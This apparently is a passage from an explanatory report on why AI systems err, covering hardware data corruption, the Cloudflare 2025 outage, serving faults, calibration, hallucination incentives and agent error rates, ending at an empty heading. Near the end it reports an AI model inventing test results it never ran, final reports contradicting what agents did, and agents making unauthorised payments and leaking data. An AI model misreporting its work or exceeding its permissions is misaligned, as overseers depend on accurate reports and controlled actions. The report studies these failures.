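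Distorted images still cause errors in recent models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta that other developers use as components. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers that describes its content. The researchers applied nine types of ordinary changes, such as JPEG compression and altered brightness, and found that the models were generally not robust to them. The changes also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used the models' output. Additional training made the models more robust without making them less useful.

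The damage depends on the type of distortion. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, became noticeably less accurate at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and at severity 4 for shot noise, which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in low light. Only these two distortions consistently reduced accuracy across versions of the model. The researchers excluded severity 5 because the distortion often hides the object completely.

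These benchmarks cover both uncertain and corrupted data. A sharp photograph of a foggy street is uncertain data because it accurately records a scene that is hard to see, while a damaged file is corrupted data. All the distortions are artificial, and developers know them in advance, so a good score is weak evidence that a system will handle a fault nobody has simulated. The benchmarks measure accuracy and don't test whether the system notices that an image is bad.

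Simple checks on incoming images only partly fill this gap. A schema check finds an image of the wrong size, and a range check finds impossible pixel values, but blurred and noisy images pass both because their sizes and pixel values are normal. A checksum detects damage that occurs after capture. Taking a second picture reveals a momentary glitch but not a dirty lens.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

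Once captured, data pass through databases, conversion programs and networks, together called a pipeline. In 2025, a pipeline fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, caused the company's worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program. Customers can block requests based on these scores. The model depends on a file listing its features, the traits of a request it uses to make predictions. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

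At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see more information about tables they already had access to. The program that generated the feature file queried this database for a list of columns without specifying which of two sets of tables to use. The query had previously returned the columns of only one set, but after the change it also returned those of the underlying tables, so the file contained many duplicates.

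The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. Cloudflare and ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18, 2025* (2025) both put the bad file at more than 200 features, and this figure explains the failure. Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features, but it describes the query's output as having more than doubled.

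The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request, a customer was using. The newer version crashed when it read a file over the limit, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages. The older version didn't produce errors but, according to Cloudflare, gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many genuine visitors. Customers on that version who didn't use the scores noticed no problem.

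The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster produced it. The network recovered and failed again as new files arrived, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack.

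At 13:05, they moved two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy, where the fault did less damage. By 13:37, they were working on restoring an old copy of the feature file. They stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. All services were working normally by 17:06.

The same bad file crashed the newer proxy version and made the older one fail silently. The crash did more damage that day, but it triggered an alarm within minutes. The older version gave requests a score of zero, which is a valid output, and customers had asked for requests with that score to be blocked. If every customer had used the older version, the fault might have lasted longer. Cloudflare could still have found it by monitoring the distribution of scores, because real traffic never consists entirely of bots.

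A schema check would have caught the bad file before it left the database, because the file contained duplicate features and far more rows than usual. A range check on individual values might have found nothing, because each row described a real column. A checksum wouldn't have helped, because the network delivered the file exactly as the program had generated it. Running the query again on another part of the cluster could have revealed a difference during the update, but once every part had the new permissions, both runs would have given the same wrong answer.

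The 200-feature limit detected the bad file, but the newer proxy was built to crash when that check failed. It could have kept using the last good file, which is how engineers eventually ended the outage. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

A change by Cloudflare's staff corrupted the data in the file, which caused either a crash or false positives. The pipeline fed a machine-learning model, but the model made no prediction error.

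### Silent data corruption in processors

Data can also change while a computer stores or processes them. In 2007, researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes of data over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). That is a little over one byte in a billion. Storage systems widely use checksums, which catch many of these errors. Errors in calculation are harder to catch because there is no correct copy to compare the result with.

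Silent data corruption occurs when a processor computes a wrong result without raising an error. For example, Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a faulty processor that sometimes computed the size of a file as 0. The software that decompressed files skipped those that seemed empty, so files went missing from a database.

Engineers used to attribute silent data corruption mainly to cosmic rays and other radiation, which flip bits at random. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Facebook (now Meta) had found hundreds of processors with silent corruption, and that the errors could also come from the device itself and be repeatable. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that minor manufacturing defects caused a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines at Google.

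Later figures from Meta and Google are close. Meta (2025) gives a rate of about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres cause silent corruption despite passing the manufacturer's tests. Google's figure covers 11 computing platforms from several suppliers and is a lower bound, because testing doesn't find every faulty chip. The agreement is encouraging, but the companies may count faults differently.

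A fault rate of one chip in a thousand is unlikely to affect someone with one computer, but a cluster of 16,000 unscreened chips would contain about 16 faulty ones. Heavy use can also expose defects that the manufacturer's tests missed (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026).

### One flipped bit

The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its value is:

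(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the sign and the fraction are 0 and the stored exponent is 126, because 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead adds 2^−24, about 0.00000006, to 0.5.

Suppose 0.5 is a predicted probability that a patient will deteriorate. The table shows which flips would pass a range check that accepts values from 0 to 1.

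| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value | Passes the range check? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | No |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | No |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | Yes |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | Yes |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 | Yes |

The range check catches the most extreme value, and the smallest change is harmless. The flips that turn a 50% risk into 75% or 100% are dangerous because staff would have no reason to doubt the result.

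The effect of a bit flip also depends on the original value. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. The top exponent bit is bit 7, so flipping it changes a number by a factor of 2^128. This bit is 1 in the number 4.0, so flipping it gives about 1.2 × 10^−38, which is practically zero. In 1.0 the bit is 0, and flipping it gives infinity. Depending on the fraction, a flip can also give NaN ("not a number"), a code for an undefined result that spreads to every later calculation that uses it.

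Meta warns that when a model is in use, one faulty machine can give wrong results to thousands of people and bypass rules on privacy or content. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites research which found that larger language models were no more resistant to random bit flips than smaller ones.

### Language-model training

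Training puts thousands of chips under heavy load for weeks or months. Corruption during training can damage the model without altering operational data, and the model's later mistakes then look like ordinary prediction errors.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's rate of one every nine days is consistent with Google's estimate. Meta's six cases were only 1.4% of unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They include only corruption that engineers noticed.

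To study real faults, Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The software they used made every healthy machine produce exactly the same result, so any difference came from the hardware.

Each training step measures the model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next word, and computes gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's weights. The errors in the gradients were at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradients. In training from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights steadily diverged. One machine made no errors for 450 steps before it started to diverge, so a short test at the beginning would have missed the fault.

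Different weights don't necessarily make a worse model. Ma and colleagues also gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one's. Their answers differed no more than when the researchers shuffled the training examples differently. On a reading-comprehension test, however, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8% and one faulty machine's model scored 0%, because its loss jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. Two other machines' models had similar jumps earlier and recovered.

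The study covered only single machines, while large training runs share gradients among thousands. The measurement itself also seemed to reduce the number of errors, because comparing intermediate results reduced the load on the chips.

Other researchers inject faults deliberately to control where and when errors occur. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during matrix multiplication while training small language models on one graphics processor. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss, and flips during the calculation of gradients did the most harm. In some runs, a gradient became infinite. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, scales down large gradients by dividing by their size. Dividing by infinity turned every gradient into zero and wasted the training step. In a cluster that shares gradients, one faulty chip could therefore waste the work of all the others,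 although the researchers didn't test this.

Some faults are harder to spot. Xia and colleagues corrupted different parts of two small language models during training and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Faults in the calculation of queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word, caused the largest lasting damage but only small jumps in loss, while faults in some other parts caused large jumps that faded. An engineer watching for jumps in the loss would tend to catch the less harmful faults.

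The two experiments partly disagree. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults during the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, had little effect on later training, but queries and keys are computed during this pass. The size of the faults may explain the difference, since Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time and flipped four bits in each. Both teams injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the results show which faults are dangerous but not how much damage a typical training run suffers.

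### Checks on hardware

Schema checks do little against faulty arithmetic, because a wrong number has the same format as a right one. Range checks catch infinities, NaNs and huge values but miss wrong values that look plausible. Meta describes corrupted gradients that stay within normal limits, so training seems to progress but the model does not improve, and engineers may take weeks or months to notice.

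Most server memory uses error-correcting codes, which can typically repair one flipped bit and detect two. These codes protect stored data but can't detect a mistake in a calculation, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out.

Engineers can extend checksums to matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of a language model's computation. Suppose a processor multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6). The correct results are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that sum by the same column also gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a fault changes 17 to 19, the results add up to 58 instead of 56, and the mismatch reveals the error.

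Computers round most numbers, so the two totals can differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that engineers must then choose a threshold for flagging errors, with a trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. The paper's method avoids rounding by using whole numbers, but a fault in the checking circuit can still cause a false alarm. Matrix checksums also don't extend easily to other kinds of calculation. The checksums didn't detect corruption reliably when Ma and colleagues tried them on the faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices.

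Repeated computation is more general, and Ma and colleagues think it is probably the best option. Repeating everything would roughly double the computation, so researchers repeat only selected steps. Altenbernd and colleagues recomputed a step when the model's weights changed unusually fast. In their smallest model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. The monitoring slowed training by about 1%. Xia and colleagues always repeated the calculation of queries and keys, monitored other parts for unusual values and rescaled the gradients. Together, these measures slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

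These methods work best when the fault is temporary. Altenbernd and colleagues switched off their simulated faults during recomputation, which made recovery easier than it might be in practice. If a chip has a permanent defect, repeating the same calculation on it may give the same wrong answer. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest using a separate machine that, at each step, repeats the work of a different machine in the cluster.

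Companies also test their machines regularly. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and runs shorter tests alongside normal work to cover the fleet within days. A test can still miss a fault that appears only with certain data, voltages or temperatures. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports from training at ByteDance that even after something goes wrong, engineers often can't tell a hardware fault from a software problem.

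### Faults in the serving software

Serving software, which runs a trained model for users, chooses a server for each request and turns the model's probabilities into text. Faults in this software can make answers worse even when the model and the chips work correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

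The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the software sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a request reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message.

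A wrong setting on some servers caused another fault, which began on 25 August. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked questions in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code contained obvious errors.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. To choose each token, the serving software first finds the most probable candidates. It used a fast approximate method for this, which sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 60%, "Lyon" 30% and all other tokens 10%. If the software drops "Paris", the probability of "Lyon" rises to 30 ÷ 40 = 75%, and the answer is fluent but probably wrong.

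Engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were running. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks and releases changes to a small group of servers first, but it did not detect the faults with these measures. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged token may not change the final answer to a test question. The company also relied too much on noisy evaluations. For example, if a model normally gets 90% of 500 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Misrouting 0.8%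 of requests would lower that score by at most 0.4 points if half of the misrouted answers changed from right to wrong.

At the peak of 16%, the same assumptions give a fall of up to eight points, which a test would probably detect if it ran on the same servers the public used. But Anthropic wasn't running its quality tests continuously on those servers. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic balancing.

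Format checks would have caught few of these errors, since most damaged answers were still ordinary text. Anthropic has added a check for characters outside the expected alphabet, which finds stray Thai characters but not a wrong English word. A checksum on the model's weights would have passed because the weights hadn't changed. Asking the same question twice is a poor test because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Comparing the probabilities that two implementations compute for the same input is a better test. Anthropic has replaced the approximate method with an exact one and plans to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its public servers.

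### Deliberate corruption

An attacker can choose changes to data that have a particular effect and pass the checks that catch accidental damage. For example, someone poisoning a hospital's data might lower one patient's recorded heart rate from 130 to 95, which a range check would accept. An ordinary checksum doesn't protect the data if the attacker can compute a new one, so engineers use digital signatures, which require a secret key. Repeating a computation on a second computer works against accidental faults because independent faults rarely produce the same wrong answer, but if an attacker changes the input before it reaches either computer, both will produce the same wrong answer. Engineers may not be able to tell from the symptoms alone whether someone acted on purpose, as when Cloudflare's engineers mistook the effects of their own faulty file for an attack.

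## Prediction errors on sound data

A model can be wrong about a patient whose readings are all accurate, complete and up to date. The error may come from the model's design, from the limited sample of patients it learned from, or from chance events that no reading could have revealed.

### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that developers train the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of patients, and ask every version about one new patient. Let *y* be the patient's actual outcome, *f* the average outcome of patients with the same readings, *g* one version's prediction, and *m* the average prediction of all the versions. The error of one version is:

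*y* − *g* = (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *g*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because *y* varies evenly around *f*, *g* varies evenly around *m*, and the new patient's luck has nothing to do with the training sample. The squares remain:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is *f* − *m*, the error that all the versions share. Variance is the average of (*g* − *m*)², which measures how much the versions differ from one another. Irreducible noise is the average of (*y* − *f*)², the aleatoric uncertainty that remains once the model has the readings.

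Suppose patients with certain readings stay in hospital for 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3 days. One version of a model predicts 6 days and another predicts 10, so their average is 8. The bias is 2 days, which is 4 when squared. The variance is 4 and the noise is 9, so the expected squared error is 4 + 4 + 9 = 17.

More training data mainly reduces the variance. In this example, no amount of data would bring the error below 13. A more complex model can reduce the bias, but Kläs points out that complexity also increases variance. Developers therefore look for a balance between underfitting (high bias) and overfitting (high variance). This pattern doesn't always hold, since some very large neural networks become more accurate as they grow. Neither more data nor a better model reduces the noise.

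Developers can't retrain a model on endless new samples, so they compare its errors on the training data with its errors on new cases. Large errors on both suggest bias or noise. Small errors on the training data and large ones on new cases suggest variance.

### Calibration

If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of deteriorating, about 30 of them should deteriorate. The table shows a made-up model that gives each of 100 patients one of two risks.

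| Predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% | 0 points |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate, weighted by the number of patients in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points. Real models give many different probabilities, so analysts first sort the predictions into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% deteriorate 60% of the time, and an equal number with a predicted risk of 60% deteriorate 40% of the time. If both groups are in the same bin, the average prediction and the observed rate are both 50%, so the calculated error is zero.

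The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the model in the table scores 0.138. The score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

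- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between the predicted and observed rates. Here it is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. Despite the name, a lower value is better.
- **Resolution** is the average squared difference between each group's observed rate and the overall rate, which is 20%. Here it is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.040. A higher value means that the model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones.
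- **Uncertainty** depends only on how common the event is. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160.

A model that gave every patient a risk of 20% would have perfect calibration and no resolution. It would score 0.160, worse than the overconfident model in the table, and would be useless for choosing whom to examine. Changing that overconfident model's prediction of 90% to 60% would remove the reliability term and improve its score from 0.138 to 0.120. Developers can often correct poor calibration easily by rescaling the output, without retraining the model. Improving poor resolution usually requires better inputs or a better model.

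### Rare events and thresholds

Even an accurate model gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare, as the eCARTv5 figures showed. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients deteriorate, and a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 180 of the 200 patients who deteriorate, but raises an alarm for 490 of the 9,800 who don't. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are true.

If 20% of the patients deteriorated, the same model would give 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be true. A hospital that buys a model because it did well in a trial among very ill patients may therefore find that a smaller share of its alarms are true on ordinary wards. When events are rare, the share of true alarms depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases this share only from 27% to 29%, while raising specificity from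 95% to 99% increases it to 65%.

The right threshold depends on what misses and false alarms cost. If *p* is the patient's risk, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. The threshold should then be:

*p* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

For example, suppose raising the threshold for the 10,000 patients reduces sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 99%. The hospital misses 40 more patients and avoids 392 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 9.8 false alarms.

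The formula also shows why calibration matters. If a model reports only half the true risk, a 5% threshold works like a 10% threshold. The hospital would then be treating a miss as only 9 times as bad as a false alarm, even though no one decided that it should.

### Fabricated answers by language models

Language models sometimes give fluent, specific and false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

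They trace such answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which can't tell valid statements from errors will also generate errors. Their proof imagines a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The test counts the model as accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The result is:

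error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the share of statements the model generates that pass the threshold and the share of training statements that do. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit to the text.

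When a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of them wrong, gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test counts the model as rejecting every date. That classifies the wrong dates correctly but the valid date incorrectly, which makes the misclassification rate one half. With δ at zero, the error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the error rate of a random guess.

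To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should give wrong answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, another that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and δ. In the birthday example, if δ is zero, the bound is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million.

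The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from other facts. Other errors occur because a model is too limited for the task, which is bias in the sense above. For example, a model that chooses each word from the previous two can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, counts letters reliably.

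The second stage, post-training, should teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

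Results that OpenAI published in 2025 show the effect. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul*, a GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of the questions in one test and got 26% wrong, while an older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. That leaves 22% correct for the GPT-5 model and 24% for o4-mini.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
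|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 model | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini wins, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The instructions would tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, because a mistake loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The calculation is the same as for the hospital alarm, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm. Stating the threshold makes the required level of caution explicit.

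### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model does not choose to guess, because it must always produce a next word and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. On this view, rewards change only the style of its output. But "I don't know" is also a series of words, and GPT-5 abstained on half of the questions. It is harder to establish that a model abstains on the right questions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that it can, at least partly, since larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

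A more serious objection is that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and tries to separate the two by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model has similarly little knowledge in both, but the honest answer differs.

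An example from Anthropic suggests that lack of knowledge can't explain every fabrication. In a coding session where it couldn't run code, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that one game strategy had won decisively in test runs that never took place. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output described the passage as an invented experimental summary. Such translations may be wrong, and this is a single case, but the model didn't need any obscure facts to report that it had run no tests.

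Developers often train models on human ratings, which may also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

Some researchers consider hallucination inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to all others. Both claims can be true, because a refusal fails to match the ground truth without being a fabrication.

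The definition also matters in the theory's earlier version, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version counts any statement absent from the training text as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate by stating a true fact that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper counts only false statements.

The mathematical argument that pretraining on arbitrary facts produces errors is strong. The claim that benchmarks cause those errors to persist is plausible and fits the o4-mini result, but the two models in that comparison differ in many ways besides how often they abstain.

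### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Recent models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, contains factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't fully right, including partial answers and refusals.

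In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. It must therefore have got about 22% wrong, more than four times Carbon's share, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

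A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score wasn't among the three highest, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

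Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Models can also be cautious about facts with few sources. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. This was the lowest rate among the models compared, and the model often answered that it was unsure.

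Figures that companies publish about their own models need to be read with care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune (2026). It also lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the models' performance. Astra had the lower rate both before and after the correction.

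OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to cause errors, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The AA-Omniscience results come from models without web search, so little can be inferred from them about a chatbot that can look up the answer.

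### Small errors over long tasks

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. If each step independently has a probability *e* of error, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
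| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step fails most 100-step tasks. Reducing its error rate tenfold lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real errors are rarely independent. They may cluster in certain tasks. If an agent makes no errors in half of its 100-step tasks and has an error rate of 2% per step in the other half, its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 57% of the tasks, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% in every task. Errors can also cause further errors. If an agent misreads a date in the second step, every later calculation that uses the date will be wrong, even if the agent calculates correctly.

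Agents can also correct their own errors. A programming agent may run a test and repair the code when the test fails. If it corrects 80% of its errors before they do harm, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Having the same model check its work is less useful when it repeats the original mistake.

Supervisors rely on an agent's reports to recover from its errors, so a false report turns an ordinary error into a silent failure. Anthropic checked training sessions for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared by several models, it found such reports in 0.18% of sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher because the check flagged only clear-cut cases.

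One common measure of reliability is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks, and errors occur at a constant rate. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes. The figures will differ if errors cluster or the agent recovers well, so a company that needs 99% reliability has to measure it directly. Even with no failures, it would need about 300 trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, which is a lot of testing for 10-hour tasks.

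There is little evidence on very long tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its behavioural tests have limited coverage of long sessions. In these sessions, software condenses the earlier part of the conversation to save space, which can change how the model acts. An agent may lose an instruction or a correction as a result, so its error rate at step 500 may differ from its rate at step 5.

OpenAI tested agents on shorter office tasks in simulated workplace applications and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy stating when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. At 3.0% per task, an agent would have a 54% chance of completing 20 independent tasks without an unintended outcome. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult,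 so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

### Abstention

A system can avoid some errors by passing uncertain cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. In OpenAI's 2025 test, the GPT-5 model answered 48% of the questions and got 54% of those answers wrong, while o4-mini answered 99% and got 76% wrong. The GPT-5 model abstained more and had a lower error rate, but it would have needed to abstain much more before anyone could rely on its answers.

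Abstention works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, abstaining on the least confident fifth of cases would send that work to people without lowering the model's error rate on the rest. Ranking cases by their likelihood of error matters more here than calibration, because developers can choose the cutoff by testing. The cutoff has to reflect the cost and accuracy of human review, since difficult cases are often difficult for people too.

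### Conformal prediction

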